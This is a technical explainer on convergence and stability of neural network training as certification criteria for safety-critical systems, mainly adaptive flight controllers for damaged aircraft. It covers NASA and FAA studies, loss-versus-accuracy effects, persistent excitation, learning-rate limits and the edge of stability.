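# Convergence time and stability of neural network training as acceptance criteria for safety-critical systems

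## Why assessors ask whether a network's training has settled

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, and a procedure called training sets those numbers from examples. Engineers have built or proposed neural networks that read fuel gauges, steer cars and fly damaged aircraft. If a system's failure can kill people, an authority outside the design team usually has to approve the system before it is used. In American civil aviation that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Approval depends on acceptance criteria, which are stated, checkable conditions the system must meet.

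Two candidate acceptance criteria concern the training itself. Convergence means that the learning process approaches a settled state and reaches it soon enough. Stability means that the process does not oscillate or diverge during training. How much either matters depends largely on whether the network is still learning once it is in safety-critical use.

### How a network learns

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Without the curve, the network could represent only straight-line relationships. The weights are adjustable and hold everything the network has learned.

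In supervised training, the most common kind for control work, developers assemble pairs of inputs and desired outputs. They run an input through the network and compare its output with the desired one. A loss function expresses the difference as a single number, which is large when the network is badly wrong and near zero when it is right. The back-propagation algorithm then works backward from the output layer to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The update step shifts every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

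*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study that NASA and the avionics maker Honeywell carried out for the FAA, describes the loss as a curve with valleys. An update can carry the weights past the bottom of a valley and up the far side, and the next update brings them back. These swings may shrink until the error is within tolerance, but they can grow if the updates are too large. A network that has settled can still be wrong, because its weights may be in a local minimum, a valley where every small change makes the loss worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere.

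The factor that scales the size of each update is called the learning rate in offline training and the adaptation gain in control engineering.

### The control loop and the damaged aircraft

In a feedback control loop, sensors measure what a machine is doing, a controller compares the measurement with the command, and actuators move to reduce the difference, which is called the tracking error. The controller's gains set how strongly it responds to a given error. If the gains are too high, the controller over-corrects and its commands oscillate. If they are too low, the response is sluggish and sometimes also unstable. Engineers have had good methods for choosing safe gains since the middle of the twentieth century, provided that the gains and the machine stay the same.

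A machine can change while it is operating. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a 2005 NASA paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes the case that motivates much of this field, in which an airplane loses an aileron, one of the hinged wing surfaces that roll it left and right. The remaining surfaces and the engines may still be enough to fly it, but only if they are controlled differently. A controller with fixed gains still responds as though both ailerons worked. When the pilot asks for a roll, the airplane makes half of one or yaws to the side, and the controller keeps sending commands to the missing aileron.

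A learning controller can help in two ways. It can re-estimate how each control input now affects the airplane's motion and recompute its gains, or a neural network can add corrections to the ordinary controller's commands, an arrangement NASA later flew on an F-15. Either way, the system has two feedback loops. The control loop turns tracking error into surface movements. The learning loop uses error to update weights or parameters, which changes the surface movements and therefore the error, so a fault in one loop spreads to the other.

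Jacklin and colleagues put the time available for useful learning at as little as a few seconds.

Airlines and air forces already use gain scheduling, in which the flight computer selects one of many precomputed sets of gains according to conditions such as airspeed and altitude. Jacklin and colleagues recommend it wherever it is adequate, because it avoids most of the problems with learning. But someone must list the conditions in advance, and Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that the possible kinds and degrees of damage are infinite.

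### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is the analysis and testing by which developers check that software does what they designed it to do. Validation tests the finished code against the requirements, which state what the software is supposed to do. A program can pass verification and fail validation if the code matches the design but the design is based on a badly written requirement. According to Jacklin, software most often fails validation because its requirements are incomplete or poorly defined. This is already a problem for the damaged airplane's controller, because nobody can specify exactly how it should respond to unforeseen damage.

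Certification is the final official judgment on a system. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), it assures society that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and it rests on scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about the system to support claims about its safety. The reference for American flight software in the 2000s was DO-178B, guidelines from the RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organizations. The FAA told developers to follow the guidelines or show compliance by some other means. Jacklin explains that the industry treated the guidelines as requirements because nobody had defined the other means.

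In a report that the aerospace research contractors Rockwell Collins and SIFT prepared for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) describe civil certification as assuming that developers completely specify and verify correct behavior before operation begins. Test results count as evidence because the software that flies is the same software that was tested. A controller that changes its own weights in flight upsets this assumption, because after the first change it may be running with values that were never tested.

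### Frozen, retrained or learning in flight

Whether that matters depends on when the weights change.

A *frozen network* learns during development, and its weights do not change after approval. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates trained such a network to convert the signals of an aircraft's fuel sensors into a fuel level. The conventional method used a lookup table that took up a lot of memory. The developers trained the network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system and checked its progress against separate data before fixing the weights. They also showed mathematically that its output could not change erratically between the tested points.

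Slow convergence in a case like this uses more of the developers' computing time but puts nobody in the air at risk. Bad convergence can do harm indirectly, because the aircraft flies with whatever weights the network had when training stopped. A network that stopped training too early may misread the fuel. One that trained too long may have fitted the quirks of its training examples and do worse on fresh data. For this reason, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) want developers to specify stopping criteria for training in *AFE 87*, the report of an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The assessor has the large advantage of being able to test the finished network, with the history of how its weights reached their final values as supporting evidence.

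A network *retrained between releases* does not change in flight, but its developers collect data from service, train it again, and issue a new version. Redman and colleagues recommend that every new version go through verification, validation and certification again before it returns to the fleet. Slow training delays corrections while aircraft keep flying with the old weights. The more serious worry is that training may produce a different network each time. A new version may handle the new data well but lose something the old version did properly, and it may behave differently from what crews trained on. Assessors therefore have reason to ask whether training is repeatable, meaning whether small changes in the data or the random starting point lead to networks that behave nearly alike. One of the project's opening questions was how much retraining a developer must do after a change to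 the sensors or the network's structure.

*Online learning* changes the weights while the system is operating, either continuously or from time to time. A damaged airplane needs this kind of learning, but the training process itself then becomes a flight hazard. If training is too slow, the airplane can leave controlled flight before the controller has adapted to the damage. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in many adaptive designs, a high adaptation gain speeds up learning but causes violent transients and poor stability, while a lower gain improves stability but slows adaptation. Adaptation must also be quick enough not to fight the inputs of the pilot, who is correcting the same airplane at the same time. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues, who prepared the F-15's networks for flight, had to make adaptation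 fast enough to help the pilot of a damaged aircraft without learning transients that get in the pilot's way.

Jacklin observes that a controller that learns online can adjust quickly and automatically after damage, but that the same ability can make a healthy airplane unflyable if the software malfunctions. Twelve years later, Redman and colleagues expected the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation to be limited to systems that do not learn in service.

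### The problem as NASA researchers stated it in 2005

Jacklin and colleagues at NASA's Ames and Dryden research centers began with the usual explanation of why a learning system would be hard to certify. Software approved under DO-178B must behave in service as it did in testing, and DO-178B contained no explicit guidance for adaptive systems. Many people concluded that software that changes itself could not qualify.

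They thought the real difficulty lay instead in proving that the learning is stable and that it converges repeatably and fast enough. Citing a talk V. Santhanam had given that summer, they noted that adaptive software is deterministic, so the same inputs and initial conditions always produce the same behavior. A learning rule is ordinary arithmetic. If engineers replayed a recorded flight through the same code from the same starting weights, they should get the same final weights.

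The point about determinism is correct but of limited use to an assessor, as the paper itself shows. Where the learning ends up depends on where it starts, as with the valleys in the loss. The networks and matrices used in flight control often have more adjustable parameters than the system has independent ways of moving, so there are usually many places where the learning can settle. Starting from identical conditions every time would restore the guarantee, but nobody can arrange that in flight, because the computer may reboot, the pilot may switch the learning on at whatever moment the aileron fails, and sensor noise differs on every flight. Wilkinson and colleagues eventually dropped the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" from their analysis and concentrated on whether people can understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation. They add that predicting how an adaptive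 system will perform requires knowing its learning history, and for the damaged airplane that history does not exist until the damage occurs.

Convergence speed and stability gave the NASA group just as much trouble. They knew of no general analytical method that could guarantee convergence within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics, and damage may well invalidate the assumptions about dynamics. Stability was also a safety matter in its own right, because a learning algorithm that wrongly estimates how the airplane responds passes its error to the controls, which can cause large fluctuations in the commands and loss of control. The group expected to rely heavily on simulation to explore these problems, but acknowledged that testing never proves the absence of errors.

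Jacklin's 2008 paper records the view of some developers that their existing methods can satisfy every DO-178B guideline for adaptive software. He partly agrees. He sorts the guidelines into 25 topics and marks only six as harder for adaptive systems, among them the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. Developers could write the documents, but DO-178B supplied no measure of whether a verification plan was good enough. That judgment fell to the FAA and its designated engineers, who had no precedent because the FAA had not yet certified an adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Jacklin thought the most important part of any acceptable plan was verifying that the learning reaches the correct values, stably and at an acceptable rate.

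John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, doubted that even this would be enough for the damaged airplane. In slides titled *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, he considered a learning controller that stays off until something breaks. He thought an automatic switch to it would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. Leaving the learning on all the time avoids the switch, but then the certification difficulties apply to every ordinary flight. For an undamaged airplane, he saw a solution in having a certified conventional controller take over whenever the learning one strays toward a set boundary. After damage, that boundary must be removed because the certified controller was designed for the undamaged airplane. Having a pilot or an automatic system decide to remove it brings back the switching problem.

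## What it means for training to converge

A sequence of numbers converges if, for any tolerance however small, it eventually comes within that tolerance of a fixed value and stays there. Engineers usually make do with a weaker version, in which someone states one tolerance band in advance and checks that the quantity enters it and stays. In both versions, "the training has converged" is an incomplete statement until it names the quantity. At least five are in use:

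- The loss converges when the error measure on the training data stops changing.
- The gradient converges when it goes to zero, so that no small change in the weights would lower the loss noticeably. Mathematicians call such a point a stationary point.
- The weights converge when the updates no longer move them.
- The outputs converge when the network's answers to given inputs stop changing. If the right answers are known, the more useful check is that the output error settles near zero.
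- The tracking error converges when the controlled machine does what it was commanded to do, to within the tolerance.

If a network's weights stop changing, its loss on fixed data and its outputs for fixed inputs also stop changing. However, the loss or the outputs can stay constant while the weights keep changing, and a network whose weights have stopped changing may still be a poor controller.

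### What a falling loss leaves open

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, which is a valley with sharpness $s$ and its bottom at $w = 0$. The gradient is $sw$, so with a learning rate $\eta$ each update multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s$. If $\eta s$ is between 0 and 2, the weight shrinks toward zero. If $\eta s$ is larger than 2, each update moves the weight to the opposite side of the valley and farther from the bottom, so it can never settle there.

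In this toy case the loss would grow without limit, but in real networks, which have many weights, it often doesn't. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes training whose steps are too large for the weights to settle at a stationary point, yet the loss still falls in the long run, with ups and downs. One possible cause is that the region around the training path has no useful stationary points flat enough for the weights to settle at.

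Something similar can happen when training uses random batches of data. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), the weights need not converge and depend on where they started, but certain measures of the network's behavior can converge in distribution whatever the starting point. Such a measure keeps fluctuating, but the pattern of its fluctuations settles.

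If a network is frozen after training, it does little harm that its weights were still changing, because the developers test the one set they keep. But they have to test the property they care about, and the loss may be a poor substitute for it. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, are the clearest example. Users judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs it sorts correctly, but training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct category.

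Berlyand, Jabin and Safsten (2020), in *Stability for the Training of Deep Neural Networks and Other Classifiers*, show that accuracy can fall during training even as the loss decreases. Suppose a network gives the correct category a probability of 0.40 and two wrong categories 0.30 each. Its answer is right and its cross-entropy loss is 0.92. After more training, the probabilities are 0.45 for the correct category and 0.50 and 0.05 for the wrong ones. The loss has fallen to 0.80, but the answer is now wrong.

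They also constructed a larger case with 1,000 examples in two categories. Between two points in training, the loss falls from 0.1845 to 0.1772 while accuracy falls from 95% to 79.8%. Nearly fifty examples were clustered on the wrong side of the decision line, and training could lower the total loss by improving those slightly, even as other examples went from right to wrong. *Stability of Accuracy for the Training of DNNs* (Shmalo, 2022) reports the same effect in a small trained network, whose accuracy fell from 48% to 38% over 25 passes through the data as the loss fell. With two categories, 48% is no better than guessing, so this run does not show a good network losing accuracy.

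A very small average loss does guarantee high accuracy. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the share of wrong answers cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. The loss of 0.1845 above therefore guarantees only 73% accuracy. Guaranteeing 99% would require a loss below about 0.007.

Berlyand and colleagues looked for conditions under which high accuracy, once reached, stays high for as long as the loss keeps falling. Nearly all examples must already be classified correctly by a wide margin, and none may be badly wrong. The training data must also contain no small isolated clusters. To test for clusters, take a slab, the space between two parallel planes in the space of inputs, and widen it by a factor $\kappa$. If $\nu$ is the share of the data inside, every slab holding more than a tiny share $m_0$ must satisfy

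$$\nu(\kappa S) \ge \min\{\delta,\ (1+\sigma)\,\nu(S)\}.$$

With the suggested values, doubling the width of any slab that holds more than about 0.1% of the data must raise its share by a fixed proportion $\sigma$, or bring it to 1%. This condition is attractive because developers could check it before training starts.

The theorem is hard to use in practice. Its proof covers only networks with absolute-value activation functions and assumes that the loss never rises. Shmalo objects that nobody can check the theorem's condition numerically, because it covers infinitely many slabs of arbitrarily small width, and that the theorem's constants are too large to be useful. His own version covers more activation functions, but he doubts that anyone could verify it fully even for low-dimensional data, and he tests a simplified form on model problems. He also gives an example in which a small cluster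 does no harm. For now, an assessor who needs accuracy has to ask for it to be measured.

### Settling in the wrong place

The loss, gradient and weights can all converge while leaving the network in a poor local minimum, and a tiny difference in the starting point can determine whether this happens. For example, the loss $(x^2-1)^2 + 0.3x + 0.4$ has a good minimum near $x=-1.04$, where the loss is about 0.09, and a bad one near $x=0.96$, where it is about 0.69. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the good minimum from $x=0.05$ but the bad one from $x=0.10$. The loss, gradient and weight converge in both runs, so a criterion that checks only whether they have settled would accept both.

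Developers of a frozen network can train it many times from different starting points and keep the best result, but a controller that learns in flight can train only once. Reloading the same starting weights at every restart would help, but it fixes only part of the starting state. The minima of the training error depend on the sensor data that arrive after the restart, which vary with the airspeed, the damage, the noise and the controller's actions at that moment. If the computer instead resumes from its last weights, the starting point depends on the whole flight so far.

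Better search methods do not always make training converge. Jacklin and colleagues note that the Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt methods converge much faster than plain descent near a solution, but often fail to converge at all unless they start close to one. NASA's Ames center built the Confidence Tool to monitor training by estimating the variance of a network's outputs as the network learns. A small variance suggests a reliable network, but the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from the global one.

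Some networks cannot reach the best solution because parts of them never learn. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the random starting weights make the sum negative for every input the unit will ever receive, small changes to those weights have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero and training never changes them. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) use this in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* to prove that training can fail to reach the lowest possible loss, averaged over all the data that could occur. The probability of failure is above zero for fully connected networks of any size that use these units, whether they are trained with gradient descent on random batches or with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts its own step sizes. For networks that are in a certain sense very deep,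 the probability approaches one.

Do and colleagues call their general result rather weak, since it does not say how large the probability is. A network can also fall slightly short of the optimum and still meet every requirement. The result is still a good reason not to write "training reaches the global optimum" into a criterion.

### When good control leaves nothing to learn from

Outputs can also be right while the weights are wrong. Suppose a quantity equals $2a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are measured inputs, and a learning algorithm has to find the 2 and the 3. It starts with both estimates at zero and changes each one in proportion to its input times the output error. If $a$ and $b$ both stay at 1, the two estimates rise together until they add up to 5. Learning then stops at 2.5 and 2.5 because the output error is zero. If the inputs later change to $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the true answer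 is $-1$ but the algorithm predicts 0.

The inputs in this example lacked excitation, meaning variation rich enough to reveal the parameters. Control engineers call an input signal persistently exciting if it never stops supplying that variation. Formally, there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that, for the vector of inputs $\phi$ and every time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \ \ge\ \alpha I.$$

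In words, the inputs must have at least some minimum component in every direction over every window of length $T$. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues simulated a problem with three unknown parameters in *Provably Correct Learning Algorithms in the Presence of Time-Varying Features* (2019). When the inputs jumped to constant values, the output error went to zero but the parameters did not reach their true values. Both the output error and the parameter error went to zero when the inputs kept varying.

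A control loop is a poor source of excitation because it is designed to hold things steady. Jacklin and colleagues describe how this can degrade the identified model. The model may be good enough for very good control long before learning is complete, and the commands then hardly change because nothing needs correcting. Sensor noise still makes the machine appear to move, so the learning algorithm keeps fitting a model that relates tiny changes in command to random changes in measurement. On average there is no such relation, so the identified model decays toward zero.

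The example comes from a helicopter study, Jacklin (1998), *Comparison of Five System Identification Algorithms for Rotorcraft Higher Harmonic Control*, which simulated a controller that oscillates the rotor blades to cancel vibration in the fuselage. The controller relies on a transfer matrix, a six-by-six table that gives the change in vibration for each change in blade command, which a learning algorithm keeps re-estimating. At step 100 Jacklin changed the true matrix abruptly. The controller diverged without learning, but with a least-squares learning algorithm the estimate was correct again by about step 110 and the vibration was soon under control. After step 170 the estimated matrix was all zeros, and the control was still very good.

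That run had no measurement noise, and the least-squares arithmetic broke down because the commands had become so constant. In runs with noise, Jacklin again found a matrix of zeros, this time because the algorithm was fitting noise. The control stayed good because the controller scales its corrections to the remaining vibration, and there was almost none. Jacklin thought a sudden change in the vibration at about that point would most likely have made the controller diverge too.

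Two remedies are to stop learning when performance is good and to add small variations to the commands as excitation. Jacklin tried both. Stopping learning whenever vibration fell below 5% of its uncontrolled level worked well without noise. With 10% measurement noise, the vibration index never fell that low, so learning never stopped. A threshold of 15% gave good results at 1% and 3% noise, but performance began to decline at 5%, and the estimates degraded seriously at 7.5%.

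Adding random variations to the controller's commands shakes the machine that the controller is supposed to keep still. For the least-squares algorithm at 10% noise, variations of 10% improved the control but not the estimates, and variations of 50% made both much worse. With a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate a little after each new measurement, 10% variations kept the estimates from diverging but slightly increased vibration. Variations of 100% reduced the error in the estimates further but eliminated all vibration control. The best least-squares results came from combining a 20% threshold, 10% variations and a larger batch of measurements.

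Jacklin and colleagues call such fixes ad hoc and very difficult to verify analytically. In the helicopter runs, for example, a threshold that works at one noise level fails at another, and its effect also depends on the batch size and the injected variations. Engineers can simulate any combination they think of, but good results for one are little evidence that another will work, and the noise level in service may differ from those they simulated.

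### Learning that never finishes

Jacklin then took the best least-squares combination and let the true matrix vary continuously, with swings of up to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The estimated matrix was further from the true one than it would have been without learning. He attributed this to the switch, which probably kept learning off during calm periods while the true matrix kept changing. He described the vibration control as "not too bad".

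Training has no settled state to approach here because the target keeps moving. An airplane that burns fuel or changes speed poses a milder version of this problem. In such cases, "converged" has to mean that the error enters a stated band and stays there while the target moves.

The width of the band depends on how fast the parameter drifts, how strongly the algorithm corrects its error, and how noisy the sensor is. Suppose the true value of a parameter moves by $d$ at every step, and the algorithm corrects its estimate by a fraction $g$, the gain, of the current error. The error then follows $e_{k+1} = (1-g)e_k + d$, which settles at $d/g$. If the parameter drifts by 1% per step, a gain of 0.1 leaves a permanent lag of 10%. Raising the gain to 0.5 cuts the lag to 2%, but increases the noise in the estimate from about 23% to 58% of the sensor noise's standard deviation. When the sensor is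 noisy, no gain brings the error to zero.

A bound on the error depends on an assumption about how fast conditions change, and an acceptance criterion must include that assumption. Sudden damage violates it because the system's parameters jump. The error will then exceed the bound, and the assessor has to know how long it takes to return.

Changing inputs can make learning unstable even if the true parameters stay fixed. Gaudio and colleagues tested a continuous-time model of Nesterov's accelerated method, which is related to the standard methods for training deep networks offline. The model became unstable as the inputs varied more, while their own algorithm, which scales its steps to the size of the current input, remained stable and converged. Evidence that a training method converges on a fixed dataset therefore does not carry over to learning in a control loop.

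### Correct parameters or adequate behavior

In one of Jacklin's runs, a Kalman filter tuned to respond cautiously to new data barely moved the estimated matrix toward the true one after the change at step 100. The matrix's error looked much like the error with no learning, but control was excellent with this filter, while the controller diverged without learning. Jacklin concluded that the filter had adjusted the proportions between the elements of the matrix, which was enough for the controller to reach the right command in several steps.

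An adaptive controller's tracking error can go to zero without its parameter estimates converging to the true values. For a controller with known basic dynamics and constant unknown parameters, Gaudio and colleagues prove that the tracking error goes to zero if the inputs stay bounded. They prove only that the parameter estimates stay bounded and, if the inputs do not change too abruptly, move ever more slowly. Without persistent excitation, the estimates need not converge to the true values. In their simulation of an F-16's pitching motion, both controllers brought the tracking error to zero.

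Jacklin and colleagues thought that proving convergence to the global minimum under all operating conditions was perhaps the hardest verification task. For many purposes an assessor doesn't need this proof. A frozen network has no single correct set of weights, because different sets can produce the same outputs, so the relevant evidence is its outputs on data not used in training. For a controller that learns in flight, the relevant evidence is the tracking error.

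Correct parameters have the advantage of remaining correct when the inputs change. Adequate estimates may fail at the next maneuver, as 2.5 and 2.5 did, and Jacklin and colleagues warn that weights near zero in one flight condition can be highly important in another. An assessor who accepts adequate behavior must therefore check that it stays adequate after a change. A useful test would keep the system in steady flight, with realistic sensor noise, for long enough that its estimates could decay, and only then change the command or fail a control surface. The helicopter controller with its matrix of zeros would have passed every check before that change. If engineers or another program also use the estimates for something else, such as predicting whether the damaged airplane can still land, the parameters must be correct, and the developers must show that the excitation is sufficient and that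 the aircraft can tolerate it.

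## How long convergence takes and how to measure it

Convergence time is the time from the start of learning until a named quantity enters a stated tolerance band and stays there. To measure it, someone has to choose the quantity, the width of the band, how long the quantity must stay inside (the dwell time), and when the clock starts. If $q(t)$ is the quantity, $q^*$ the value it should reach, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, $D$ the dwell time and $t_0$ the start of the clock, the convergence time is

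$$T_c = \min\{T \ge t_0 : |q(t)-q^*| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \in [T,\,T+D]\} - t_0 .$$

The convergence time reported for a run depends on the quantity measured and the threshold chosen. If the error in a weight shrinks by 10% at every update, it falls to a tenth of its starting value after 22 updates, to 1% after 44 and to 0.1% after 66. The loss in the previous section's one-weight example is proportional to the square of the weight's error, so it falls to 1% after 22 updates. Two developers using a 1% threshold could therefore correctly report 22 and 44 updates for the same run, one by measuring the loss and the other by measuring the weight's error.

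A band stated as a percentage of the initial error is easier to meet when the initial error is large, because it allows more error to remain. For an aircraft, an absolute band is safer, for example within one degree of the commanded pitch angle.

The dwell time matters because an oscillating quantity repeatedly passes through the band. A pitch error that swings between plus and minus 5 degrees every two seconds spends about 0.13 seconds inside a one-degree band on each pass, so a test with a 0.1-second dwell would accept it. A dwell time longer than half the period of the slowest expected oscillation prevents this. If the learning can decay, the dwell must be much longer. In Jacklin's noise-free helicopter run, the estimated matrix became correct but was all zeros about 60 steps later, so a test with a 50-step dwell would have accepted it.

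For a damaged airplane, convergence time should be measured from the moment of damage. If the software takes half a second to notice the failure and turn learning on, the airplane is leaving its intended path during that half second, and a measurement that starts at the first update leaves out that time.

### Iterations and seconds

Jacklin and colleagues split convergence time into the number of iterations an algorithm needs and the time the computer takes for each one. They note that real-time systems had until recently been limited to algorithms that need little computation, such as the Kalman filter and steepest descent. Faster computers allow more elaborate algorithms, some of which may learn more per iteration, but these converge sooner only if they save enough iterations to make up for the extra computing time each one takes. For example, an algorithm that needs 10 iterations of 200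 milliseconds takes 2 seconds, while one that needs 44 iterations of 12.5 milliseconds takes 0.55 seconds.

A desktop simulation can count the iterations needed for convergence, but the time they take must be measured on the flight computer. Jacklin and colleagues say engineers should test execution speed there, and add that computers also differ in their exception handling and numerical routines. The relevant figure is the time taken by the slowest iteration, since a late update delays the control command that depends on it. Sensors also impose a limit, because if they deliver 80 measurements a second, any extra iterations between measurements reuse the same noisy reading.

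### The slowest direction sets the time

In the one-weight valley from the previous section, with curvature $s$ and learning rate $\eta$, the error after $k$ updates is $(1-\eta s)^k$ times its starting value. The table shows the error for several values of $\eta s$, with a starting error of 1.

| $\eta s$ | Each update multiplies the error by | Updates to reach 1% | Total distance the weight travels |
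|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 44 | 19 |
| 2 | −1 | never | unlimited |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | never | unlimited |

A product of 0.1 gives the same convergence time as a product of 1.9. With 0.1 the weight approaches its target from one side, but with 1.9 it jumps across the target at every update and travels 19 times as far. If that weight fed a control surface, the surface would swing back and forth 44 times. Both runs would pass a time limit, so a criterion for learning in flight also needs a limit on overshoot or on the number of reversals.

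The product $\eta s$ must stay below 2, so for a given curvature $s$ the learning rate must be smaller than $2/s$. The last two rows are at or beyond this limit.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the error on a quadratic loss can be split along axes that evolve independently, each with its own curvature. Its example has curvatures of 20 and 1. The steeper direction requires a learning rate below 2/20, or 0.1. At 0.09 the error shrinks in both directions. At 0.11 it still shrinks in the shallow direction but grows in the steep one, so training diverges.

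The steep direction thus limits the learning rate, which slows convergence in the shallow direction. With curvatures of 1.9 and 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, the error in the steep direction falls to 1% of its initial value in 44 steps. The error in the shallow direction shrinks by a factor of only 0.999 per step and takes about 4,603 steps. At 80 updates a second, that is about half a second for the steep direction and 57.5 seconds for the shallow one. Raising the learning rate hardly helps, because it must stay below 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Even at the best learning rate, the shallow direction takes about 4,375 steps, or 55 seconds. If the steeper curvature were 0.1, the learning rate could rise to nearly 20, and both directions would settle within 231 steps, or 2.9 seconds. At the best learning rate, convergence time therefore depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

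An engineer who watches the total loss may miss slow convergence in the shallow direction, because the steep direction usually contributes most of the loss at the start. If both weights begin with an error of 1, the shallow direction contributes about 0.05% of the initial loss. After 22 steps, the loss has fallen to 1% of its initial value, but the shallow weight has moved only about 2% of the way to its optimum.

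Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, often speeds up convergence, but it also changes the curvature above which training becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues show that this threshold is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ with Polyak's version and $(2+2\beta)/(\eta(1+2\beta))$ with Nesterov's, where $\beta$ is the fraction carried over and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 1, the thresholds are 3.8 and about 1.36. A direction with a curvature of 1.9 would be stable with Polyak's version but unstable with Nesterov's, so evidence that a learning rate is safe applies only to the algorithm used to obtain it.

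### Training near the threshold

A neural network's curvature changes as its weights change, so a learning rate that starts below the threshold may not stay below it. Cohen and colleagues studied this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data for every update. They found that the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, tended to keep rising while it was below $2/\eta$. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which lowers the largest stable learning rate by a factor of about 350.

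With ordinary learning rates, the sharpness rises to $2/\eta$ and then hovers at or just above that value, while the loss falls unevenly, as in the unstable convergence described earlier. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. One proposed explanation is that the real loss is not exactly quadratic, and when the weights swing widely across a steep valley, this difference pushes them toward a flatter region, where the swings die down.

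Training can avoid the edge of stability, but it is slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 iterations at a learning rate small enough to remain stable throughout and 1,000 at a larger one.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models train this way too. They examined more than 3,000 saved points from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million weights, and found the edge of stability in much of the training but not all of it. It disappeared after a large enough cut in the learning rate and when each update used only a small batch of data. When the learning rate peaked at 0.04, it was on average about ten times the estimated critical value, which was too high even for this regime, and the final loss was worse.

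Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They varied both batch size and learning rate and concluded that most language-model training is at an edge whatever the batch size. With small batches, the random differences between batches set the edge. They argue that Cai and colleagues, by changing only the learning rate, could not separate this kind of instability from the ordinary kind. The two groups also used different quadratic approximations, which may account for some of the disagreement. Both accept that random data can move the threshold away from $2/s$. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) had already shown that training on batches can be unstable while the largest curvature is below $2/\eta$. A controller that learns from noisy sensors is in a similar position, so keeping its adaptation gain below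 $2/s$ does not by itself show that the learning is stable.

The formulas above are a fair guide to how much training remains if the curvature is measured late in training, but a poor one if it is measured early, at least for models like the one Meterez and colleagues studied. In a related test, they took a language model with 150 million weights, replaced its loss with a quadratic approximation at ten points in training, and checked how long each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The approximation made 10% of the way through training lasted for at most 0.3% of the full training budget, and the one made 90% of the way through lasted for 8.4% to 10%.

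At low learning rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of iterations needed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten variants of gradient descent. They multiplied the learning rate by the factor by which each variant amplifies a constant gradient, which is 10 for ordinary momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. When they plotted progress against this effective rate times the number of iterations, the runs at low rates nearly coincided. Near the edge of stability, the curves separated and the choice of variant began to matter.

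If developers will freeze a network after training, an assessor should not require its loss to fall at every step, since that would reject much ordinary training. If the network keeps training in flight, the oscillating weights are helping to fly the airplane, and the oscillation may not show in the loss until later. In one run that Cohen and colleagues describe, the weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude once the sharpness crossed the threshold, but the loss kept falling smoothly until it spiked about 215 iterations later. At 80 updates a second, the oscillation would grow for about 2.7 seconds with no sign in the loss.

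### How much time the aircraft allows

The controlled machine determines how fast learning has to be. If damage makes an airplane unstable, a small deviation from steady flight grows exponentially at first. Let $x_0$ be the deviation when the damage occurs, $x_{\max}$ the largest deviation from which the airplane can recover, and $T_2$ the time in which the deviation doubles. The time available is then

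$$T_{\text{allowed}} = T_2 \log_2 \frac{x_{\max}}{x_0}.$$

With a doubling time of one second, a deviation of 1 degree reaches a limit of 16 degrees in four seconds. If the damage itself throws the airplane off by 4 degrees, two seconds remain. If the deviation starts at 1 degree but doubles every quarter of a second, it reaches the limit in one second, which is 80 updates at the rate used above. Detecting the failure and moving the control surfaces take up part of this time.

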